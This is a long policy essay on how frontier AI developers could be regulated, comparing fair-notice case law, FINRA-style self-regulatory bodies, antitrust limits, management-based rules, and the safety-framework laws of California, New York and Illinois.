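The two rulings are compatible, although they come from different courts and the second court left open much of what the first decided. Together they imply that a regulator may accuse a company of violating a broad standard if the company could have applied that standard to itself, but that any order the regulator then issues, backed by further penalties, must name the acts it requires.

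Boshell, in *The LabMD Case and the Evolving Concept of "Reasonable Security"*, thought the decision put the FTC's existing data-security orders in doubt. From 2019 the agency wrote more detailed orders, with terms on matters such as staff training, access controls and encryption. In California, Bonta's suit against OpenAI seeks an injunction as well as penalties. A judge who granted the injunction would face the same problem of wording, although the LabMD ruling does not bind California's courts. An order not to run a certain kind of experiment on a network connected to the internet would avoid the dispute between experts that an order to "test adequately" would invite, but writing it requires enough knowledge of such experiments.

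### Hazards that an industry recognizes

American workplace law includes a broad standard that depends on what employers know. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Department of Labor, writes detailed standards for particular dangers. Where no specific standard applies, the general duty clause of 1970 requires employers to keep workplaces free of "recognized hazards" that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. To establish a breach, the department must prove that a hazard existed, that the employer or its industry recognized it, that it was likely to kill or seriously injure, and that a feasible way existed to remove or materially reduce it.

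A danger that everyone in an industry knows about is a recognized danger, even if no one guards against it. In *SeaWorld of Florida, LLC v. Perez* (2014), Judges Rogers and Kavanaugh disagreed about how far this principle goes. In February 2010, a killer whale named Tilikum pulled the trainer Dawn Brancheau into a pool during a show in Orlando, and she drowned. OSHA cited SeaWorld for letting trainers work close to killer whales without protection.

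Judge Judith Rogers, writing for the majority, found plenty of evidence that SeaWorld recognized the hazard. Tilikum had killed a trainer at a Canadian park in 1991. SeaWorld did not let its trainers swim with him, and it kept visitors several feet away. Its incident reports described other whales biting trainers and pulling them into the water, and its managers had repeatedly urged caution. SeaWorld argued that its training program kept the risk under control, but Rogers took the precautions as evidence that the company knew the whales were dangerous.

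Using a company's own precautions in this way has a drawback, because a firm that writes down its dangers creates evidence against itself. Staying silent would not always protect the firm, since what the wider industry knows also counts. If frontier developers had a similar duty, their safety frameworks would make it easy to prove that they recognized a danger. The dispute would then probably be about whether a given safeguard was feasible.

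SeaWorld also claimed that it had no fair notice that it would have to use barriers or keep trainers at a distance. Rogers answered that SeaWorld had used such measures itself after earlier incidents. The company pointed out that California's inspectors had issued no citation after a whale dragged a trainer underwater at its San Diego park. In their report, the inspectors had called SeaWorld a recognized leader that followed industry standards, but they had also warned that only ending work in the water could guarantee trainers' safety. SeaWorld lost despite being a leader in its industry, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that employers only have to do what their peers already do.

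Judge Brett Kavanaugh, now on the Supreme Court, dissented, relying on an earlier ruling about a chemical plant to argue that the clause does not reach the normal activities of an industry. The department said it would never ban tackling in football or speeding in stock car racing, and Kavanaugh could see no principled difference between those sports and a show built on close contact with whales. He took no position on whether the show was too dangerous. He argued that Congress, state legislatures or courts hearing injury claims should decide that, not the Department of Labor under a vague clause it had never used in this way.

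Rogers replied that nobody had raised football at the earlier stages of the case. She added that SeaWorld had stopped its trainers from swimming with the whales after Brancheau's death and never claimed that this hurt its profits, so close contact could hardly be essential to the business. Her reply is convincing about SeaWorld, but she does not explain what separates a whale show from football. Kavanaugh's test has a worse problem, because he would let the sports and entertainment industries define their own normal activities, at least until a legislature or a court in an injury case steps in. That comes close to letting an industry set the standard it is judged by. A frontier developer could reasonably say that releasing ever more capable models is its normal activity.

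OSHA has since come to agree with the dissent. In *Occupational Safety and Health Standards; Interpretation of the General Duty Clause* (2025), published in the Federal Register on 1 July, it proposed to stop using the clause against risks that are integral to a professional or performance-based occupation and that the employer cannot remove without fundamentally altering the activity. OSHA expected the change to affect only about 1,500 employees. However, its list of affected sectors is open-ended, and it left the key terms undefined and asked the public whether to define them. Companies would therefore lack clear notice of whether they were exempt.

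The proposal drew 865 comments. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that focuses on low- and middle-income workers, asked OSHA to withdraw it, while Mondaq's *OSHA's Proposed General Duty Clause Modifications* defends it as narrow and blames the hostile response on a misunderstanding. More than a year later it was still only a proposal. The government's regulatory agenda of July 2026 listed a public hearing for August, according to J. J. Keller's *OSHA publishes long-awaited Regulatory Agenda* (2026). But *Hearing and Post-Hearing Procedures for OSHA's Proposed Deregulatory Rules*, by OSHA's head, David Keeling (2026), scheduled four hearings, none on this subject. In late October the list of rules awaiting White House review, *Executive Order Review Search Results*, included nothing from OSHA.

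### Notice in name only

Critics of this view say that notice of a vague duty is not real notice. A company told to be reasonable knows that it may be punished, but not for what. It learns what the duty requires from the judgment against it, which is what the maxim against retroactive punishment was supposed to prevent. The losing companies in *Wyndham* and *SeaWorld* are poor examples of this injustice, because Wyndham had allegedly left card numbers in readable text and SeaWorld had already adopted the precautions in question. The objection is strongest where careful people disagree about what to do, as often happens in a new field.

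Regulators usually give fair notice by publishing guidance. The FTC's security guide was not binding, but it made Wyndham's claim of surprise hard to believe. A regulator can publish a guide within months and revise it when methods change, which suits a duty whose content keeps changing, such as the European Union's duty to follow the state of the art. But the people who write the guidance have to know what good practice looks like. If developers, outside testers and officials are all still guessing, a guide would make the duty clearer but not better. Officials may also start to treat their guide as law, although no legislature voted for it.

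A regulator can also warn before it fines. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first breach of Section 5. It must first obtain an order, and it can then seek penalties if the company breaks that order. By then the company has been warned by name, provided the order is specific enough to follow. The drawback is that the company faces little penalty for the first offense, and the victims have already been hurt. That may be tolerable when a hotel loses card numbers, since banks can cancel the cards. It is a poor arrangement when a first offense could do so much harm that preventing a second is hardly the main worry.

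The remaining answer is to make penalties rise with the clarity of the duty, as happened in the SeaWorld case. The department called the violation willful and proposed a fine of $70,000. The administrative judge who first heard the case reduced the charge to a serious violation and the fine to $7,000, partly because no specific standard covered work with killer whales and partly because nothing showed that SeaWorld had known it was breaking the law. Both amounts were trivial for a company of that size. SeaWorld's shows changed because the company had to keep trainers and whales apart, and the lower fine did not affect that requirement. The next marine park could not expect the same leniency, because its managers could read the judgment.

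## The view that firms should agree on rules and police each other

The judges in the SeaWorld case had to use incident reports and the company's own precautions to work out what a careful marine park would do. Supporters of self-regulation would rather have people in the industry answer such questions. They think firms should write conduct rules together, promise to follow them and accept penalties from each other for breaking them.

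These firms would not need an established practice, because a promise can create a duty that nobody has performed before. If a builder agrees to finish a bridge by June and to pay $10,000 for each day it is late, the agreement binds him even if every earlier bridge in the country opened late, and he can hardly call the payment unfair. Similarly, if six frontier developers signed a contract to buy outside tests before every release, it would bind those that had never bought such tests as much as the rest.

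Promises justify compensation more easily than punishment. An American court will make a builder who finishes late pay a reasonable estimate of what the delay costs, but it will not enforce a sum that the parties chose only to punish him. Clubs and trade associations have more freedom to fine or expel members under their own rules, perhaps because a member who dislikes the rules can resign. Much of the argument therefore depends on whether members are free to leave.

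Supporters also argue that firms know more than officials do. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, points out that developers keep the details of training and testing secret, and that only insiders have much of the know-how that matters. Government pay scales make it hard to hire those insiders, and a rule written for one model may be out of date when the next is released.

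Thomas mainly argues that competition pushes AI companies to weaken their safety practices. Anthropic dropped a safety guarantee for new models because it saw little sense in binding itself while competitors were "blazing ahead," and OpenAI cut the time it spent on testing before release. If he is right, these companies might welcome a rule that none of them would follow alone. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants regulators to wait for a shared practice, since competition may keep one from forming even where every firm thinks it a good idea.

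### How a self-regulatory organization works

A self-regulatory organization (SRO) is a private body that writes and enforces binding rules for its industry under a government supervisor. Most proposals for an AI SRO use the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as their model. FINRA oversees more than 3,000 American brokerage firms, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for financial markets, supervises it.

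A brokerage has to join FINRA before it can deal in securities with the public. It registers its staff, pays fees that fund FINRA, and accepts FINRA's rules, including any adopted later.

To make a new rule, FINRA files a proposal with the SEC, which publishes it for comment. According to Thomas, a minor change takes effect at once, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse it, while a substantial revision needs SEC approval first, which often takes a few months.

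FINRA's examiners then inspect the firms' books and investigate suspected breaches. A member must hand over records and answer questions, and refusing is itself an offense. The examiners work full-time for FINRA, so brokers do not inspect their rivals themselves.

If the firm and the examiners cannot settle a case, it goes to a hearing. The panel usually consists of a professional hearing officer and two people from the industry, chosen because they know how the business works. It can order a fine, repayment to customers, a suspension or a permanent bar. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

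### How joining became compulsory

Congress built on an existing practice when it wrote self-regulation into federal law. Stock exchanges had been disciplining their own members for more than a century when the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 let them continue, with the new SEC in reserve. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, said the government would keep a loaded shotgun "behind the door" and hope never to use it. The Cato Institute quotes his remark in an August 2026 article on copying FINRA for AI.

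Dealers who traded outside the exchanges had less of a tradition. The Maloney Act of 1938 let them form their own associations, and the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) registered the next year. Joining was voluntary, but the law allowed members to refuse outsiders the discounts they gave each other. Dealers who didn't join had to trade with members at the same prices as the public, so few could afford to stay out.

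In 1975 Congress made more of the SROs' rules and disciplinary decisions subject to federal review, and gave the SEC wider power to change those rules and to enforce the law directly. In 1983 Congress generally required brokers to join an SRO, as Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy recounts in the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026). The NASD merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange in 2007 to form FINRA.

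A broker today must accept FINRA's rules or find other work, and consent given on those terms cannot justify much. The authority to punish a broker now comes mainly from the statute and from the SEC's approval of the rules. A frontier developer that had to join an SRO before selling a model would be in the same position. Supporters can answer that members still elect part of the board and help draft the rules. That gives members a say in the rules, but a firm that loses the vote still has to obey.

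### "Just and equitable principles of trade"

FINRA's broadest rule is a single sentence requiring members to observe "high standards of commercial honor and just and equitable principles of trade." The phrase is older than FINRA and does not mention any particular act.

The rule lets FINRA punish misconduct that nobody thought to forbid. Henry Vail, a broker, misappropriated money from a political club while serving as its treasurer, which suggested that he could not be trusted with customers' savings. No securities rule covered the accounts of political clubs, but the NASD disciplined Vail under its version of the rule, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision in 1996.

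When a broker has broken no other rule, the SEC asks whether the conduct was unethical or in bad faith. It treats conduct as unethical if the conduct departs from moral norms or professional standards. Moral norms were enough to decide Vail's case, since everyone knows that a treasurer may not take the organization's money. In a case that depends on professional standards, the panel's industry members can apply those standards only if the profession has them and the members share them.

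Firms that agree on an open standard therefore still need an established practice. Six developers could all promise to act honorably and still disagree about whether two weeks of outside testing is enough. A panel of their peers would have no common view to apply, and its ruling would surprise the losing developer as much as a judge's would.

In *General Bond and Share v. SEC* (1994), an appeals court limited the rule. The brokerage General Bond had taken payments from companies to make a market in their shares, which means publicly offering to buy and sell them. Such payments can mislead investors, who may take a dealer's offer as a sign of real interest in the stock. The NASD had told its members in a notice that it considered such payments improper, and it punished General Bond for breaching just and equitable principles.

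The court set the sanctions aside. Under the 1975 reforms, an SRO has to submit new rules to the SEC, and an interpretation counts as a new rule unless existing rules fairly imply it. The court decided that the ban on payments was a new rule, and the NASD had never submitted it. The NASD later adopted an explicit ban with the SEC's approval.

General Bond had agreed to the broad standard, and the notice had told members how the NASD interpreted it. Neither was enough to justify punishing the firm, because Congress had also given the SEC and the public a say in the NASD's rules. An AI body with similar powers could probably use a general duty of honesty to punish a developer for faking test results, but it could not safely punish one for skipping a test that the body's staff had only recommended in a circular.

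### The proposals of 2026

Thomas's April article proposed that Congress require every frontier developer to join an SRO. The SRO would build on the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group to which every major American developer except Elon Musk's xAI belonged. If a developer released a model without finishing the required safety tests, the SRO could suspend the model, impose a fine with the force of federal law and, in extreme cases, bar the company from operating.

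Three months later Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, gave the private body a smaller role. Its staff would audit developers throughout each model's life, even if the company uses the model only internally. Disputes would go first to a process meant to fix the problem, and formal hearings would be rare. The private body would impose the lighter sanctions, such as extra tests for a borderline model or closer monitoring of a repeat offender, and leave suspensions and large fines to the government supervisor. Thomas would build that supervisor out of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's unit for testing AI.

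Between the two articles, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) recommended a "frontier AI regulatory organization" under federal oversight. Each developer would publish a safety framework, and outside auditors would check once a year whether it had followed that framework. Before releasing a materially new model, the developer would declare to the body that it had followed its framework. Google names no penalty for a false declaration or a failed audit. Companies could plan corrections before the auditors finished their report, which would then go to the body in confidence. Walker (2026), Google's president of global affairs, called the audits "voluntary" in a post introducing the paper, *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*.

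Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, went further in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He suggested that developers first submit models for testing voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. He mentions no fines, but keeping a model off the American market would cost a developer far more than most fines. He also thought the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies if the danger became serious enough. He wanted the body running "before year-end," according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

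The Trump administration was considering its own version. *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, a Bloomberg report reprinted in Claims Journal, described a plan for an independent regulator that would report to the SEC. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan, and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing it in July. The report did not specify what the tests would be, who would pay for them or what the SEC would do, and it did not mention sanctions.

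By the autumn the companies were going ahead without the government. OpenAI announced on 15 September that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The three had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to a report by The Information cited in Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). The draft was probably connected with the Bessent plan, although the report does not name that plan. The companies hoped to launch their body by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying auditors, but nobody had yet said what it could do to a member that broke those standards.

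Federal policy moved in a different direction in October. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) describes a new AI task force that would consult companies, consumers and religious organizations, among others. Clayton knows FINRA well as a former chairman of the SEC, but the task force is not a supervisory body. By the middle of the month, the White House and some of the leading developers had released a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities." In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) welcomes it as a path toward self-regulation but notes that it is voluntary and leaves questions open.

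Thomas's design is the only one of these with a worked-out scale of penalties, and no government has adopted it. The companies' own plan is the closest to starting. Because membership is voluntary, it has the most genuine consent behind it, but a member could also respond to a heavy penalty by leaving.

### Few members, large interests

Critics fear capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates. FINRA has thousands of members, but an AI body might have only a dozen, and the largest developers could write rules that suit their own methods or set the membership threshold where it hurts newcomers. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* adds that a company that proposes the rules also helps decide which dangers count as AI problems.

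Self-policing went wrong in the 1990s on Nasdaq, the stock market that the NASD then ran. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz found that dealers almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar for the shares of many large companies. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, which raised investors' costs. The SEC reported in 1996 that dealers had harassed colleagues who offered better prices, and that the NASD had failed to police the market properly.

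The dealers had an established practice in the full sense, since they followed it and criticized anyone who did not. They policed each other energetically, but against their customers' interests. Peers will enforce the rules they care about, which may not be the rules the public needs.

Thomas replies that the SEC responded to the scandal by requiring more public members on the board, and that a new body could include them from the start. FINRA's board now has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. Thomas would give independent governors a majority of two or three, have the developers elect the industry governors (the April version gave every firm its own seat), and let the supervisor decide who must join. Hassabis would instead have the body set the benchmarks that define a frontier developer, which seems riskier if existing members have much influence over it.

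Thomas's design weakens the protection by requiring a candidate for an independent seat to win majorities of both the industry governors and the independent ones. Thomas wants board members whom the industry respects, but this requirement gives the companies a veto over the people who are supposed to watch them.

He also expects rivals to want each other examined, because every rule costs some firms more than others. That may be true of a rule that one company has already spent money to follow. But a company that presses for a harsh penalty this year may be the defendant next year, and in a group of six it will know which firms it has angered. Thomas counters that a small membership would at least make hiding harder. But Bernie Madoff, who concealed an enormous fraud among thousands of brokers, had served on the NASD's board.

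Other writers would keep the expertise without having firms police each other. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standard-setters and auditors to a regulator controlled by the White House. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us*, accepts a narrow role for SROs but would not let them replace public oversight. Hoefer supports an SRO but would have any compulsory version expire after five years unless Congress renewed it.

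### Public power in private hands

The American constitution limits how much governing power Congress can give to private groups. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers, with the agreement of miners' representatives, set binding wages and hours for the rest of the industry. Agreement among most of the industry did not give it the right to regulate competitors who had not agreed. Four years later the Court upheld a revised coal law in which private boards only proposed prices and a government commission decided.

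SROs depend on that second arrangement. Judges accept them as long as the private body stays subordinate to a public one, but disagree about how closely the public body must supervise it. Courts have repeatedly considered this question in cases about the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, which Congress recognized in 2020 to run national rules on doping and track safety. An appeals court ruled against the authority in 2022 because its supervisor, the Federal Trade Commission, could not change its rules. Congress quickly gave the commission that power. The same court then accepted the rulemaking but objected in 2024 that the authority could investigate and bring cases with too little federal control. Two other appeals courts disagreed, and in 2025 the Supreme Court told the lower courts to reconsider.

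FINRA tried to expel Alpine Securities, a Utah brokerage, through a fast procedure that would have put the expulsion into effect before the SEC reviewed the merits. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), an appeals court in Washington, D.C., concluded at a preliminary stage that this was probably unconstitutional. Expulsion, FINRA's heaviest penalty, puts a broker out of business, so a later win at the SEC might not save it. FINRA changed its rules, and in April 2026 a district court rejected Alpine's broader challenge, according to the Washington Examiner.

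Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, contends that FINRA is unconstitutional altogether, because its staff enforce federal law without being appointed as the constitution requires for federal officers. Morgan works for the Washington Legal Foundation, which has made the same argument in a pending court case. Thomas values private boards because presidents, who can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, could not dismiss a private board's members. That independence is close to what Morgan objects to.

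The safest reply is to leave serious penalties to the government. Thomas's second design does this, and both Hoefer and the Cato article would require federal review before a private body's decision could keep a model off the market. This would probably satisfy the court in *Alpine*. But the firms would then police each other only in small matters. An official would decide on large fines, and that official's authority would need some justification other than the firms' agreement.

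Speed is also a problem. A broker that stays open during an appeal may harm some customers, but a dangerous model could do much more damage in the same weeks. The Cato article suggests setting fixed deadlines for federal review and deciding in advance which safeguards apply during an appeal.

### When the supervisor takes over

Even a well-designed body may not stay private for long. The Cato article calls the history of securities regulation a gradual "federalization," in which each reform gave the SEC more say over the rules until the private regulator worked much like an agency. Looser supervision makes another constitutional challenge more likely, but tighter supervision brings the approvals, appeals and delay that supporters wanted an SRO largely to avoid.

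Thomas would try to limit the supervisor's power by statute. The supervisor could ask for a rule on a listed subject by a deadline and write its own if the response was inadequate, but it would have to give reasons and would be subject to court review. The Cato article proposes splitting the work among several small bodies instead. A cybersecurity body might answer to the federal cybersecurity agency and a biological risk body to the health department, with CAISI setting minimum standards for all of them. Small bodies would be easier to supervise, but the article concedes that a developer would look for the most lenient one.

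A government takeover may matter less than it seems. Congress regulated brokers more tightly after experience had exposed gaps in their self-regulation, and by then the SEC had decades of rules and trained examiners to work with. If an AI body spent five years developing tests that a government agency then adopted, its founders might feel cheated, but regulators would have a much clearer practice to enforce. The drawback is any harm that occurs before the agency takes over.

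### Agreements between competitors

Antitrust law forbids competitors to agree on restraints of trade, and good intentions are not a defense. The National Society of Professional Engineers banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap work would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978, holding that a profession could not defend a ban on competition by claiming that competition itself was harmful. Developers who agreed to delay releasing their models until each had done more testing would be making a similar argument.

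Firms that jointly penalize another firm can be liable under antitrust law. In 1959 the New York Stock Exchange ordered its members to cut their private telephone and wire connections to Harold Silver, a Dallas dealer who was not a member, without telling him why or giving him a hearing. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Supreme Court held the exchange liable. The Court reasoned that a self-regulatory organization's legal duty to discipline could excuse some collective action against a firm, but not action taken without fair procedures.

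In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement. The Associated Press reported the suit in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

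The suit looks weak if it rests only on public statements. Executives who say similar things have not necessarily agreed on anything, and American law protects companies that jointly ask the government for regulation, even regulation that would limit competition. It does not protect a private deal about when to release models. Hassabis has suggested that a standards body might coordinate a slowdown, and that coordination would need a firm legal basis.

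Thomas wants Congress to write an antitrust exception for safety coordination into the statute that creates the SRO. Until then, he suggests, the president could sponsor a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that can shield such agreements from antitrust liability. By contrast, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

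No statute would authorize the body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to launch, and no one would supervise it. It could publish test methods with little legal risk. But if it told its members and their cloud providers to stop dealing with a developer that had failed a test, the developer could sue much as Silver did, and the three companies could not cite any law that gave them a disciplinary role.

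## The view that regulators can enforce what firms write for themselves

A developer that fails an industry body's test can question its competitors' legal authority to punish it. A legislature can avoid that problem and still leave the details to the firms by ordering each one to write a plan for controlling the dangers of its own work. A public regulator then penalizes any firm that departs from its plan. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) gave this approach its name.

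The statute requires each firm to have a plan, but the plans may differ, so supporters do not need firms to share a practice or agree with each other. Each firm chose the words that the regulator will hold it to, so it can hardly complain of surprise. Wyndham could argue that nobody had told it which security measures to take, but a developer cannot say the same about outside tests if its published plan promises one for every major release.

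Coglianese and Lazer expect managers to follow their own company's rules more willingly than the government's, because they find the company's rules reasonable.

### Equipment, results and plans

A regulator could order a chicken sausage factory to buy a certain cooker, which would be a technology rule, or limit the bacteria in the finished sausages, which would be a performance rule. The regulator could also require the factory to find out where bacteria might get in and write down how it will stop them.

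A 1996 US Department of Agriculture rule requires meat and poultry plants to write their own plans for controlling hazards. Each plant lists the hazards at every stage of processing and picks the points where it can control them, such as cooking or chilling. It sets a limit for each point, such as a minimum temperature, and writes down how it will check the limit and what it will do if a batch misses it. Inspectors do not approve the plan in advance, but they can read it and the plant's records, and can cite the plant if the plan falls short of the department's criteria. The department also limits E. coli and salmonella directly.

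Coglianese and Lazer think planning rules make most sense where officials cannot easily measure results, and where firms differ so much or change so fast that no single technology suits them all. If results are easy to measure, a performance rule is usually better because each firm can meet it in the cheapest way. If firms work alike and their technology is stable, officials can prescribe good equipment.

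Frontier AI clearly meets the condition about results, since nobody can measure how much a test lowered the chance of a disaster that has not happened. It is less clear whether the field meets the other condition. The few developers work in broadly similar ways, but their methods change within months, and Coglianese and Lazer count an industry as uniform only if its technology is also stable.

The regulator must also be able to judge a plan. Congress's auditors reported in 2002 that meat inspectors typically did not know enough about microbial contamination to evaluate the plans they were supposed to enforce. A state attorney general's office would probably find an AI developer's plan at least as hard to assess.

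In Coglianese and Lazer's model, a firm first decides whether to plan, which costs *C*, and then whether to carry out the plan. It learns *M*, its gain or loss from carrying out the plan, only after planning. A firm that expects to gain more than *C* will plan without any law, and it will carry out the plan if *M* is positive. If *M* is negative, the firm will follow the plan only when the expected penalty for ignoring the plan exceeds the loss. They think firms most often lack sufficient reason to do either, so the law has to compel both. Safety testing at a frontier developer probably fits that description, because a test delays a release and may turn up a reason to delay it further.

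### Factories that had to plan

The best evidence on planning laws comes from pollution regulation. Massachusetts requires plants that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to study how those chemicals move through the plant and to write a plan for using less of them. A state-authorized planner must certify the plan, but the plant has no duty to follow it and the public cannot read it. The law's supporters expected managers who looked for waste to find savings. In one survey that Coglianese and Lazer cite, about 80% of plants reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified.

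Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, tested such laws on a larger scale. Fourteen states adopted them for toxic chemicals in the 1990s, so she could compare plants that had to plan with plants that didn't, using data that followed just over 31,000 manufacturing plants over time. American factories might have been getting cleaner anyway, so a before-and-after comparison alone could have overstated the laws' effect. Plants under the planning laws cut their toxic releases by more pounds than the others, and they were more likely to reduce pollution at its source.

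The main weakness is that plants report their own releases, and a plant that has just written a plan may also count its chemicals differently. Bennear checked for one form of this by testing whether the regulated plants reported fewer chemicals. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* used differences in the timing and content of states' pollution-prevention programs, and likewise found strong evidence of an effect on releases. In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash accepted that such strategies can work but thought the results unlikely to be "significant or reliable enough" to make them the mainstay of environmental policy.

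These findings apply only partly to AI. A factory that wastes less solvent buys less of it, so the plan was often in the factory's own interest. An AI developer that pays for outside tests may improve its reputation somewhat, but it saves nothing on materials. Regulators could also measure whether the laws were working by totaling the pounds of chemicals, but AI safety has no comparable measure.

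### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025), which took effect in January 2026, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Its heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

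The act requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework for catastrophic risk. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

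The framework has to describe how the developer approaches ten matters:

- using national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices;
- setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assessing models against them;
- applying safeguards that depend on those assessments;
- reviewing the assessments and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house;
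- using outside parties to assess risks and safeguards;
- updating the framework;
- protecting unreleased models from theft or tampering;
- identifying and responding to serious incidents;
- making sure that its own staff carry all this out;
- managing risks from in-house use, including models that get around oversight.

The developer must review the framework every year. With each new model, it must publish a report that summarizes its risk assessments and discloses how far outside evaluators took part. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of risk from in-house use of its models, normally every three months. A separate rule forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

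Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

Penalties depend on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for them. The act does not specify whether a developer that ignores its framework for a month commits one violation or thirty. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and avoid false statements, but the penalty section covers only large developers.

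Lawmakers had considered a stronger law. An earlier draft would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, and late changes cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The new maximum is small for the companies concerned, since a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue takes in that much about every 26 minutes.

The act also includes a finding that the major developers had already made it an industry best practice to create, use and publish safety frameworks, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. The legislature therefore put the practice of writing frameworks into law without choosing among the frameworks' commitments, which still vary a good deal between developers.

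### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the condition that lawmakers amend it. The original bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, an open standard that a court could have used to overrule a developer's judgment about its own model. The amendment, signed in March 2026, dropped that ban and brought New York "neatly into alignment with California," according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* notes that New York kept stronger oversight and a shorter deadline for reporting incidents than California. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, call the remaining differences "minor but meaningful" and think the convergence matters more.

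Other states are considering similar laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports signs of a consensus that developers should implement and publish safety frameworks. It cites bills in Michigan and Massachusetts alongside the three states' laws. These bills would require a document that the major developers were already publishing.

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed that state's law on 6 July 2026. It goes beyond the other two by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Under the bill that the Illinois Senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor sees the unredacted documents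 and reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describing any material departures. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with framework and audit duties from January 2028 |
| Ordinary deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
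| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

In all three states, only the attorney general can seek these penalties. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits under their acts, while California lets employees sue over retaliation for whistleblowing. According to AEI, all three laws center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the states have in effect set a national standard, because large developers operate nationwide.

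Illinois's audit requirement addresses a weakness in the California and New York laws. The law firm Akerman observes that those laws provide no clear way to check whether a developer follows its framework. The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer complies with the act and with the developer's own plan, but has no duty to say whether the plan would keep anyone safe.

### The firm that promises nothing

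Suppose firm A commits in its framework to have outside experts test every model before release, while firm B commits only to decide case by case whether to involve outsiders. Over two years each firm releases ten models. Firm A has nine of them tested and skips testing the tenth because a rival is about to launch, while firm B has none tested. Under SB 53, firm A owes a penalty and firm B has probably complied with its own plan.

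Penalizing only firm A is arguably fair, because it broke a promise that customers and officials may have relied on, while firm B misled nobody. But both firms' lawyers will learn from the penalty that firm A can avoid a fine next year either by testing every model or by rewriting one sentence of its framework, and that rewriting is cheaper. SB 53 allows the rewrite. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, but the act does not require the justification to be good.

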